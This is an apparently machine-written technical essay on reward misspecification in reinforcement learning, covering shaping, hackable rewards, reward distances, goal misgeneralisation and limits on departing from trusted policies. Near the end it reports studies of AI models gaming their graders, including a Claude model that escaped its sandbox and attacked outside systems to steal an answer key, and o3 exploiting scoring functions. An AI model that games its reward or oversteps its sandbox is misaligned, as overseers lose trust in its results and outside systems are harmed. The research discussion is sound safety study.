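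The bicycle example shows why. Suppose the agent with shaping starts with all its estimates at 0 and moves from the first place to the second. It receives −1 + 3 = 2, so its estimate for that move was 2 too low. The other agent receives only −1, but it already values the second place at 3 and the first at 0, so its estimate was also too low by −1 + 3 − 0 = 2.

The two agents' estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a given state. Most rules for choosing actions, including epsilon-greedy, depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates, so both agents choose actions with the same probabilities. These learners will behave the same whether a designer puts this kind of guidance in the reward or, as Sutton and Barto advise, in the initial estimates.

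How easy a reward is to learn from therefore depends on the learner's initial estimates. A badly chosen potential can make learning hopeless without changing which policies are optimal. Wiewiora points out that if the estimates start too low, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If they start too high, the time grows only polynomially, at least in environments without randomness.

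Even the ideal potential works better with some initial estimates than with others. In the maze with potentials, the right move earns 0, so an estimate that starts at 0 doesn't rise when the agent tries that move. The agent then has no reason to prefer that move to untried ones. If all the estimates start slightly below 0, the right move's estimate rises above the others the first time the agent tries it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this effect on a 25 × 25 grid.

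Wiewiora's proof is for Q-learning and extends to algorithms with similar updates. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict, and cites a proof by Gupta and colleagues that some shaping speeds up learners that build a model of their environment. A neural network also has no table of estimates to fill in, so shaping may be the more practical way to guide it.

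### Shaping for agents that learn as they act

A potential that depends only on the current state can't reward an agent for having discovered something. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, let the potential φ depend on the whole history h of training:

F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

Lidayan and colleagues treat the learning algorithm as a policy that chooses each action based on everything the agent has seen so far. The best algorithm is the one with the highest average return over a stated range of possible environments, including what the agent earns while learning. They prove that added rewards are guaranteed to preserve the best algorithm if, and only if, they have this form. This definition is explicitly about learners, but the guarantee is for an ideal learner, which explores exactly as much as is worthwhile.

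A second theorem covers ordinary training, where the aim is a good final policy. If φ never falls during training and has an upper limit, its increases, and therefore the bonus, must eventually become too small to matter. From then on, the best policy under the shaped reward is almost as good on the task as the best policy overall. The bird that kept searching the same place for worms did so only because its bonus lasted.

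The experiments included Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to back up one slope of a valley to gain enough speed to climb the other. Lidayan and colleagues trained PPO with three kinds of added reward, using ten seeds for each:

- **Distance from the bottom of the valley, as a direct bonus.** The car got further early in training but then learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus.
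- **The same distance as a potential.** The car did not exploit the reward, but it learned no better than without shaping, possibly because it lost reward whenever it rolled back.
- **The greatest distance so far, smoothed over time, as a potential.** The car learned to reach the goal sooner and did not exploit the reward.

Both potentials protect the optimal policy, but only one helped PPO. The theorems don't predict which.

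### Agreement on every pair of policies

If a learner may stop short of the optimal policy, the two rewards also need to agree about worse policies. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards "hackable" relative to a set of policies if they rank some two policies in the set in opposite orders, and "unhackable" otherwise. In an unhackable pair, one reward may still score two policies equally when the other doesn't.

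The corridor with the faulty sensor gives an example with three policies. The table shows their long-run scores per step.

| Policy | Designer's objective | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Work | 1 | 1 |
| Stand at the faulty sensor | 0 | 3 |

If the set contains only the first two policies, the rewards are unhackable. Adding the third makes them hackable, though neither reward has changed, because the training reward ranks that policy above working and the objective ranks it below. A planner that looks ahead seven steps or fewer never chooses the third policy, so the set of policies in this definition serves as the learner's search range.

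Random choices can also make two rewards hackable. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The designer's objective values each room at 1, but the training reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. The rewards are unhackable if every policy is a fixed list of rooms. If the robot can also choose at random, it could clean the kitchen every time and the attic half the time, which scores 1.5 on the objective and 0.5 on the training reward. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

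Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The geometry behind Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, which treats policies as points and rewards as directions, helps explain why. If two rewards point in different directions, some small step raises one score and lowers the other, and the set of all random policies has room for that step.

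If a finite set contains policies that behave differently, any objective has an unhackable partner that neither ranks the policies identically nor scores them all equally. The set of all deterministic policies in a small problem is one such finite set. Limiting the set instead to policies that score well on the training reward, or to almost deterministic ones, doesn't guarantee such a partner, because both sets still contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

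PPO agents and language models normally do make random choices, so for them nearly every training reward that differs from the objective in more than scale or shaping is hackable, including many that work well. Under the definition, a reward is hackable if a bad exchange of one policy for another exists, even if training is unlikely to make it. This includes pairs that pose little danger, where the designer would much prefer the policy with the low training reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

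They conclude that developers have to prevent exploitation by limiting the available policies or by controlling optimisation, both of which are decisions about the learner.

### Distances between rewards

Since exact agreement is so demanding, some researchers measure how far apart two rewards are. Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It begins by removing any potential-based shaping from each reward R:

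C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here A is a random action, and S and S′ are random states. The next step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, which are moves from one state to another:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only in scale and shaping, 1 if they are exact opposites, and about 0.71 if they are unrelated.

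Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret, which is how much worse the optimal policy for the training reward does on the designer's objective than the optimal policy for that objective. The limit is proportional to both the distance and a number K, which depends on how much more often the optimal policies make a transition than it occurs in the sample. If an optimal policy is certain to make a transition that is one in a million in the sample, K is at least a million and the limit is useless. The guarantee therefore depends on the learner finding an optimal policy and on the sample covering the transitions that policy makes.

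To test this weakness, the researchers designed a reward called Mirage for a maze where the agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They compared it with rewards they had learned from data.

| Training reward | Distance, data from random actions | Distance, random and expert data | True return after training |
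|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | less than 0.001 | less than 0.001 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

With data from random actions, Mirage looked closer to the true reward than either learned reward, but policies trained on Mirage did far worse. Adding expert data revealed Mirage's flaw because the mixed runs often got past the wall and then strayed from the goal.

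A reward with a low average error can also lead to very bad behaviour. Suppose the training reward in the corridor is too high by 3 at the faulty sensor, but only one transition in 100,000 in the test data occurs there. The average error is 0.00003. A planner that goes to the sensor and stays there gets a reward that is too high by 3 at almost every step, and does no work. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, make the general point that accuracy on a test set guarantees accuracy only in situations like those in the test set, and optimising a reward changes which situations arise.

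Sampling more widely also has a drawback. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values can be inaccurate.

Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances, also called STARC, that take account of how the environment works and come with a stronger guarantee. Let J be a policy's score on the designer's objective and d the distance between the objective and the training reward. If policy π₂ does at least as well as π₁ on the training reward, then:

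J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J − lowest J) × d

U is a constant for the environment. Because π₁ and π₂ can be any two policies, the limit applies to every learner whose training doesn't lower its training reward, however far it ends up from the optimum. EPIC has no guarantee of this form. The researchers also prove a lower limit, so a large distance always means that a serious loss is possible. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically, and any other measure with both limits must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

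The researchers compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. A STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.86, and EPIC at 0.78. In larger tasks, the distance must be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far off. In a task with a simulated robot arm, a shaped copy of the true reward should have been at distance 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true one. They ranked the three rewards correctly, but a developer couldn't take a figure like 0.90 as evidence that a reward is flawed.

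### Ambiguity that does no harm

When developers learn a reward from people's choices or demonstrations, many rewards usually fit the data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. The paper works out which changes to a reward affect which results. For example, ambiguity about potential-based shaping never matters if the aim is to compute an optimal policy.

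The same applies to language models. Suppose one reward model scores three answers 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0, 0.9 and 1. Best-of-n sampling makes the same choices with either, and the optimal policy under both is to always give the best answer. But a language model that gives the best answer 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time averages 0.6 under either reward model. The first reward model therefore ranks it above a language model that always gives the middle answer, and the second ranks it below. If training has to stop short of the optimum, the choice of reward model could affect which policy it produces. Specifying what the reward is for therefore involves specifying something about the learner.

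### Which definitions are free of a learner

| Definition | What it assumes about the learner |
|---|---|
| Same optimal policies | It finds an optimal policy at a given discount factor |
| Value-iteration test | The same, with the participant's discount factor and the planner's stopping rule |
| Shaping that preserves the best learning algorithm | It explores and learns as well as possible |
| Unhackable rewards | It can reach only a given set of policies |
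| EPIC's limit on regret | It finds an optimal policy, and the sample covers where that policy goes |
| Harmless ambiguity | It uses the reward in a given way |
| STARC, or identical rankings of all policies | Nothing, though the limit on losses applies only if training doesn't lower the training reward |

Only the definition in the last row doesn't depend on a learner, provided that the discount factor is the designer's own. A small STARC distance protects against exploitation with any learner, but not against a weak signal. For example, the STARC distance between the maze's exit-only reward and the version with potentials is zero, but an agent with a discount factor of 0 can learn the way out only from the version with potentials.

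Two rewards at distance zero from each other can also produce different amounts of exploitation if neither is close to the objective. STARC ignores the scale of a reward, but scale changes how much a KL penalty restrains the model. In the earlier example with poor answers, good answers and exploits, the model gave good answers 66% of the time at a pressure of 6. Multiplying every reward by 3⅓ without changing the penalty has the same effect as raising the pressure to 20, which lowers the share of good answers to 13%.

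## Is "misspecified" ill-defined without a named learner?

Most of the definitions that name no learner still assume something about one. This invites a stronger claim, that "misspecified" has no definite meaning until someone says what will be trained on the reward. The argument runs as follows:

1. A reward is misspecified if training on it yields behaviour that is bad by the designer's objective, and not otherwise.
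2. What training yields depends on the learner.
3. So whether a reward is misspecified depends on the learner.
4. So "misspecified" has no definite meaning until someone names a learner.

Plenty of evidence shows that results depend on the learner. *Checking the Checkers* reports another example from Lv and colleagues, who trained language models on deliberately corrupted rewards. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed.

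Results also depend on the prompts. Mao and colleagues gave one version of OLMo-2 random rewards for answering "questions" made of random tokens. When they left the instruction to solve a maths problem in the prompt, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real arithmetic problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The reward, model and algorithm were the same in both cases, so the argument that "misspecified" is ill-defined without a named learner would also require naming the prompts.

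If the definition in step 1 is right, step 3 follows. The disputes are over that definition and over whether "misspecified" lacks a definite meaning just because it depends on the learner.

### Counterexamples to the definition

People who judge rewards by faithfulness say a reward can be good even if the agent behaves badly, just as directions to the station can be correct even if the driver can't read them. The exit-only maze reward is faithful, even though an agent with a discount factor of 0 wanders.

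Goal misgeneralisation is harder to set aside as a special case than weak signals, which leave an agent wandering and having learned nothing, because the misgeneralising agent becomes skilled and then uses its skill for the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a video game with obstacles, enemies and one coin per level. The only reward was 10 for getting the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

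The designer wants the learner to get the coin, and only getting the coin is rewarded, so the reward is faithful. Defenders of the definition could reply that the training levels made the reward ambiguous, because a reward for reaching the end would have been given on exactly the same runs. On this reply, the designer's specification is the rewards the learner received, not the formula in the code, and those rewards never distinguished getting the coin from reaching the end.

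The reply works less well for an experiment in which the rewards did contain the missing information. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a grid world where collecting an apple gave a reward of 1 and hitting a monster gave a reward of −1. Shields protected the agents but gave no reward. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. It earned rewards for apples during training, but it learned to concentrate on shields. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and got fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes.

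An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps behaved well with the same reward. Under the definition, the reward would be misspecified for one agent and not for the other, although the designer's mistake was making the episodes too short. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by calling feedback incorrect only if the optimal behaviour under it is undesirable.

The definition also fails to count some rewards as misspecified when it should. The coin-flip reward that helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B would not be misspecified for that model, even though it contains no information about mathematics. The reward from the corridor's faulty sensor would not be misspecified for a planner that looks too few steps ahead to go there.

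Researchers also don't generally define "misspecified" relative to a learner. Pan and colleagues call all nine of their rewards misspecified, whether or not the designer's score fell. Booth and colleagues call a reward "invalid" only if it encodes the wrong task, and they distinguish this from "overfit".

### Rewards as training tools

The best case for the definition comes from Alex Turner, an AI researcher who argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimisation target. In Turner's account, a reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it. Suppose a robot earns a reward for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up, but the robot will not necessarily pursue the reward itself. On this view, the reward is a tool for shaping the learner and need not specify a goal, so it makes more sense to ask whether it produced the intended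 result than whether it is correct.

*Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises a related essay by Turner. He criticises the plan of capturing what people want in a training objective and then getting an AI to care only about that objective. He argues that each step adds an unnecessary difficulty or rests on an unnecessary assumption.

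Some experiments fit this view. For lifetimes of a certain length, the reward that worked best in Sorg's experiments penalised fish, the food the designer valued most. Calling that reward misspecified because it disagrees with the designer would ignore why it was chosen.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers paired it with a bot that visited them in a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and did far worse than a random policy. The agent's inputs included its past rewards, so it could in principle have detected the mistake, but it behaved as if its goal were to follow its partner.

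Critics in the forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* respond that some methods clearly search for high reward, such as best-of-n sampling and the game-playing program AlphaZero, which plans ahead for wins. Turner limits the claim to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the environment, but one reply argues that even these can produce an agent that pursues reward.

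The reply gives the example of a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network trained by a policy-gradient method learns to pull the left lever, and it keeps doing so after the reward moves to the right lever. The same method can train a network with a memory, which receives its past rewards as input. When the reward moves, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches to the other, with no further training. The reward and the training method are the same, but only the network with a memory acts as if reward were its goal.

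Whether a reward works as a goal therefore also depends on the learner. For a planner, it makes sense to ask whether the reward is the right goal. Even if a learner never pursues reward, its designer can still meaningfully compare the reward with the objective, though Turner's argument gives the designer a reason to care less about the comparison.

### Relational words can be precise

Even if the definition is right and whether a reward is misspecified depends on the learner, it doesn't follow that the word is ill-defined. Whether something is poisonous depends on the species and the dose, and an amount of chocolate that is harmless to a person can kill a small dog. Toxicologists state both, but "a poisonous mushroom" is clear enough in everyday speech because everyone assumes that a person will eat a normal helping.

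*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives "misspecified" a relational definition of this kind. The user has a set of expectations, such as that a robot will reach one state and never enter another. A reward that looks right to the user is misspecified if, in the environment the robot really faces, at least one optimal policy breaks an expectation. Whether a reward is misspecified therefore depends on the expectations and the environment, but it has a definite answer once those are fixed.

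In Mechergui and Sreedharan's example, a robot can press either of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user has mixed up which is which. Any reward the user would accept therefore sends the robot to the unsafe state. They conclude that a single "true" reward need not exist for both the user's picture of the task and the real task.

An unstated learner can also easily change, as it does between two definitions in their paper. The informal definition in the introduction refers to the policy the agent finds, much as step 1 does, while the formal one refers to optimal policies. If an agent doesn't reach an optimal policy, its reward can be misspecified under the informal definition but not under the formal one.

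Mao and colleagues define another relational term, "reachability", as the best average performance a given model can attain through further training. The definition requires a task, a training budget and a set of permitted training procedures, and they treat these constraints as part of the measurement. Reachability is well defined even though its value can change with the budget.

Faithfulness is relational too, since it requires a stated objective. *Checking the Checkers* gives the example of a program that rewards a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. The program is right if the designer wants only correct answers, but not if the designer wants valid reasoning.

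A relational word does become unclear when the context doesn't settle what it is relative to and the candidates give different verdicts.

### Four ways to complete the word

"Misspecified" could mean misspecified for the learner being trained, for the learners now in use, for every learner up to a stated strength, or for an ideal optimiser that always finds an optimal policy. The table applies these readings to four cases.

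In the two corridor cases, the learner explores at random, and one visit to the far end determines its final behaviour. The designer wants at least 80% of training runs to end well. The learner at hand trains for 10,000 episodes, the learners in use train for 5,000 to 20,000, and the stated limit is a million episodes. In every case, a reward is adequate for an ideal optimiser only if all the policies that are optimal under it are good.

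| Reward | Misspecified for the learner at hand? | For learners in use? | For every learner up to a limit? | For an ideal optimiser? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a faulty sensor | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Corridor with a real payoff at the far end | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accurate reward model with low variance | Yes, for Pythia if training is short | Yes for some policy-gradient training, no for best-of-n | Yes | No |
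| Coin flip for maths answers | No, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Yes for most models outside the Qwen family | Yes | Yes |

Each row contains both a yes and a no, so in all four cases a bare "misspecified" is ambiguous.

**The learner at hand** is the easiest reading to test, but the verdict may change with a different learner. The coin flip also passes under this reading, because it requires only a good result.

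**Learners in use** are the relevant ones for someone who publishes a reward for others to train on. Muslimani and colleagues came close to this reading when they averaged results over 54 learners. Under this reading, the verdict on a reward can change even if the reward stays the same. If typical training in the corridor grew to 100,000 episodes, the learner would find the faulty sensor in most runs, and a reward that used to pass would fail.

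Requiring a reward to work for **every learner up to a limit** fails all four rewards, because the range includes learners too weak to learn from a faithful reward as well as learners strong enough to exploit a bad one. A designer worried only about exploitation could count only that kind of failure, and then only the reward with the faulty sensor would fail. The limit also needs a unit, such as episodes or steps of foresight.

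Judging a reward by how **an ideal optimiser** would behave gives a verdict that doesn't change when developers upgrade their models. Shah and colleagues use this reading, as do Mechergui and Sreedharan in their formal definition. Booth and colleagues approximate the ideal optimiser with value iteration. The verdict can still depend on the optimiser's settings. For example, if a reward model's scores are very close together, the best policy under a KL penalty would be almost the same as the starting policy.

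This reading also rules out some rewards that would work very well in practice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward learned from judgements that reflect how promising a state is rather than the reward it gives. In its three-state example, an agent waits in state 1 for a chance to move on, receives a reward of −1 in state 2, and receives a positive reward in state 3 before starting again. State 2 is promising because state 3 comes next. The paper proves that, if the reward in state 3 is large enough, the optimal policy for the learned reward is to stay in state 2 forever, for a true reward of −1 per step.

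Suppose the payoff is 10 and the chance of leaving state 1 is one in ten per step. Going round the loop then earns an average of 0.75 per step, which is the best possible score. Apart from a constant, the learned reward is 0 for state 1, 7.5 for state 2 and 9.25 for state 3. A planner that considers only the reward of the next state always moves on, because each move leads to a higher reward or at least offers a chance of one. It therefore earns 0.75 per step, although an ideal optimiser would perform very badly with the same learned reward.

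### Whose fault is a failure?

If an agent ignores the coin, asking what the designer would change may not settle whether the reward or the learner is at fault, because more than one change may work. In the corridor, for example, the designer can stop a planner from exploiting the sensor by repairing the sensor or by shortening the planner's foresight.

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem without changing the reward or the algorithm, by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *CoinRun* (2023) changed the learner instead. Its agent learned the intended goal using an algorithm called ACE, which kept learning on levels with the coin in new places but received no reward information there. Editing the reward is the least promising repair because, on the original training levels, any reward for approaching the coin also rewards approaching the end.

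Whether to change the reward or the learner often depends on which is easy or possible to change. Sorg and colleagues kept the planning depth of short-sighted birds fixed and gave them a new reward at each depth. Counting worms may still be the right objective, and even a good reward for a bird that can plan further ahead.

Another approach is to improve the learner and observe how its behaviour changes. Problems caused by a weak signal should shrink, while exploitation may increase. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a case where this approach would give the wrong diagnosis. Suppose an agent plans with learned models of its environment and of the reward, and the reward model is biased. Improving the environment model can then make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal, so its behaviour gets worse as it becomes more capable, even if the designer's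 reward was correct.

Shah and colleagues offer a better way to divide the blame, based on three objectives from Ortega and colleagues. These are the objective the designers intend, the one they train the system on, and the one that best describes its behaviour. A gap between the intended objective and the training objective is a fault in the reward, while a gap between the training objective and the behaviour comes from the learner or the situations it trained on.

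*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur together. They can also offset each other, as when Sorg's penalty for fish compensates for an agent's short lifetime.

Applying this scheme requires knowing which rewards the system received. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If it had seen few harmful requests in training, it may have wrongly carried over its habit of giving informative answers. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they might have preferred this answer to a refusal. Shah and colleagues think it is unclear which explanation is right.

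### What each side can defend

The strongest argument for naming the learner is that people usually call a reward "misspecified" to predict or explain bad behaviour, and the word alone isn't enough for either. This argument doesn't require the word to be meaningless without a learner. Almost every training reward for a realistic task differs from the designer's objective, yet many of these rewards work well, and faithful rewards can fail. Someone who knows only that a reward is unfaithful would also need to know about the learner, the environment and the training budget to judge whether to expect trouble from a particular model.

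The strongest reply is that a reward can have a fault before anyone trains on it. The corridor's sensor registers work that nobody did, and an engineer who notices this should repair it without asking how far ahead the planner looks. Researchers also need to be able to describe the flaw independently of the result. Pan and colleagues reported that larger networks did no harm with four misspecified rewards, which they could do only because their definition of "misspecified" did not include harm.

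The reply refutes step 4 as written, because "unfaithful to this objective" has a definite meaning even when no learner is named, but it doesn't answer the complaint about prediction. A writer can address both points by describing the flaw and stating separately which learners it affects.

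## What a verdict from one learner says about a stronger one

Nobody can tell whether a flaw in a reward will affect the next model until someone has trained or analysed that model. A developer who keeps a reward because it trained the last model well is assuming that it will train the next one well too.

### When the set of policies grows

Let Π be the set of policies the old learner can find, and Π′ the larger set the new learner can find, which contains Π. If each learner finds the policy in its set with the highest training reward, the new learner gets at least as much training reward as the old one, because the old policy is still available to it. But the new policy may be worse than the old one by the designer's objective.

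Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner earns reward for each gram of dust it collects, and its owner wants clean floors. The robot gains one ability at a time.

| Latest ability | Policy with the highest reward | Dust collected | Floor left clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses open floor | Vacuums the open floor | 60 g | 60% |
| Fits under furniture | Vacuums everywhere | 80 g | 80% |
| Empties its own bin | Dumps the dust and collects it again | 500 g | 20% |
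| Leaves the flat | Vacuums the flat, then a building site | 2,000 g | 80% |

An owner who tested the first two versions would see both numbers rise. The fourth version does well again, so success with a very capable learner doesn't guarantee success with a less capable one.

The old result carries over if every policy in Π′ that earns at least as much training reward as the old policy also meets the designer's bar, and the new learner earns at least that much. If the new learner finds the best policy in Π′, a reward that is faithful over Π′ is enough. The result also carries over if training keeps the new learner within the range of policies already tested. For example, training might end before a robot that can empty its bin ever tries to. But the same number of training steps may take a stronger model much further.

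A good result is weaker evidence than it seems when designers reached the reward by trial and error. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) points out that designers who edit a reward until the agent behaves well have a guarantee only for the training environment. The result is similarly limited to the learner they tested, because their edits remove the flaws that learner exploits and leave those it can't.

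### What a tested reward is evidence for

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a reward as evidence about what its designer wants. They assume that a designer is more likely to choose a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × average of w*·φ(ξ) over runs ξ drawn from π(ξ | w̃, M̃))

Here w̃ is the training reward and w* is the designer's objective. Both are lists of weights on φ(ξ), the features of a run, such as how much grass the robot crosses. M̃ is the training environment, and π is the designer's model of how the agent will behave when given a reward. A larger β means the designer chooses rewards more reliably. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible objective.

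The experiments use a grid world where a robot should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map also has 5% lava, which the designer forgot about. Any reward weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the designer's choice of weights carries no information about lava. The robot samples several plausible objectives and plans for the worst of them, which usually takes it around the lava. A robot that optimized the reward as written drove into lava more often.

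Those experiments change the environment, but the formula also contains π, the model of the agent. To see why π matters, suppose that in the corridor with the faulty sensor, the designer chose a reward of 3 per step at the far end over a reward of 0. Before taking this choice into account, we think standing at the far end is equally likely to be worthless or really worth 3 per step.

If the designer tested with a planner that looks seven steps ahead, both rewards led it to work, so the designer's choice between them leaves the probability that the far end is valuable unchanged at 50%. If the planner looked eight steps ahead, the chosen reward sent it to the far end. With β = 2 and scores measured per step, a designer would choose that reward 98% of the time if the far end were valuable and 12% if it were worthless, so the probability rises to 89%.

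An eight-step planner that assumes the designer tested the reward on a planner like itself will be fairly confident that it should go to the sensor. If it knows the test planner looked only seven steps ahead, the test gives it no evidence for going there, and a cautious plan is to keep working.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list several limits of their method. A robot that plans for the worst also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. The method needs a prior that includes something close to the true objective, and it assumes that designers make simple, unbiased errors. It also requires computing how the agent would behave under many alternative rewards. For a large language model, doing this exactly would require a separate training run for each reward.

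More tests can narrow the possibilities. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines these rewards as observations about the intended reward. Testing with several learners could also narrow the possibilities, provided the learners differ in what they can reach.

### Testing with the strongest optimiser available

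Before training the intended model, a developer can try to break the reward with the strongest optimiser they have. In a small problem, this could be an exact planner. For a language model, it could be best-of-n sampling with a very large n, or a training run with a larger model.

Failing to find an exploit is weaker evidence about a reward than finding one, which gives the developer something to fix. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers tried to elicit exploitation by training Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on coding problems with known loopholes, but failed. They had chosen those sizes partly to fit their computing budget. A developer who didn't know about the loopholes might have concluded from the same runs that the reward was sound.

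The tester also has to cover the situations in which the learner misbehaves. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments they knew were exploitable, and the model learned to exploit them. In simulated security tests, it also broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, which the starting model never did. Yet it behaved well in tests that had no clear grader, and the researchers say ordinary behavioural tests would hardly have revealed the problem.

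### Stating a range of validity

A developer can also publish a reward with a description of the learners it has worked for, much as a manufacturer states a load limit. The description would cover the algorithm, the model, the training budget and the strength of any penalty.

A verdict on a reward should also cover what the model can see and change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7% of runs on one set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks. One possible reason is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on the research tasks. METR notes that those tasks may also have been harder, and that they used different supporting software.

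A stated range shows which learners are untested but doesn't predict how those learners will behave. Even within that range, behaviour may change suddenly between two tested sizes or, as with the vacuum cleaner, get worse and then recover.

### Limiting departure from a trusted policy

Another approach is to restrict how far any learner can move from behaviour the designer trusts. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define exploitation relative to a "base policy", such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. They call a training reward a proxy if its correlation r with the objective is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if an optimal policy for it scores worse on the objective than the base policy.

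They prove that for any policy:

gain on the objective ≥ (1/r) × (gain in training reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in units of its standard deviations. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how much more often the new policy visits certain states and actions than the base policy does. It is the ratio of each state-action pair's frequency under the new policy to its frequency under the base policy, minus 1, averaged over what the new policy does. If the new policy does anything the base policy never does, there is no guarantee.

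The theorem has no term for the learner, so a developer who knows r for the base policy can apply the same limit to policies from weak and strong learners. When r is 0.8, the training reward has to rise by more than 0.6 × √χ² before the formula guarantees any improvement.

A quantilizer limits departure from a trusted distribution of actions more simply. It ranks the actions in that distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm of any kind rises by at most the same factor. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in a paper summarised in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015).

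The earlier language model starts with 91% poor answers, 8% good ones and 1% exploits. A quantilizer with q = 10% gives 80% good answers, 10% exploits and 10% poor ones. With q = 1%, it gives only exploits. These figures would be the same if an exploit earned a million times more reward, because only the order of the rewards matters. A more capable agent might rank the answers better, but the 1/q limit would still apply.

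The theorem from Laidlaw and colleagues can help choose q. For a single decision, a quantilizer's χ² is 1/q − 1. If the training reward is normally distributed under the base policy and r is 0.8, choosing from the top 20% raises the reward by 1.4 standard deviations and guarantees a gain of at least 0.25 standard deviations on the objective. Choosing from the top 10% raises the reward by 1.76 standard deviations, just short of the 1.8 needed to guarantee a gain.

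MIRI warns that quantilizers depend heavily on the trusted distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of actions at each of three steps can make a particular sequence of actions 1,000 times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. The tenfold limit on each step therefore offers little protection if the harm comes from the whole sequence.

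In longer tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues limit changes in the states the agent reaches as well as in the actions it takes. In the glucose task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes similar actions to the base policy but leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They also prefer χ² to KL divergence because it penalises rare behaviour more heavily. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, making a one-in-a-billion answer appear once in 100 attempts gave a KL divergence of only about 0.15, whereas the χ² divergence would be about 100,000.

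The table gives median scores on the objective over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on states and actions | Trained on the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
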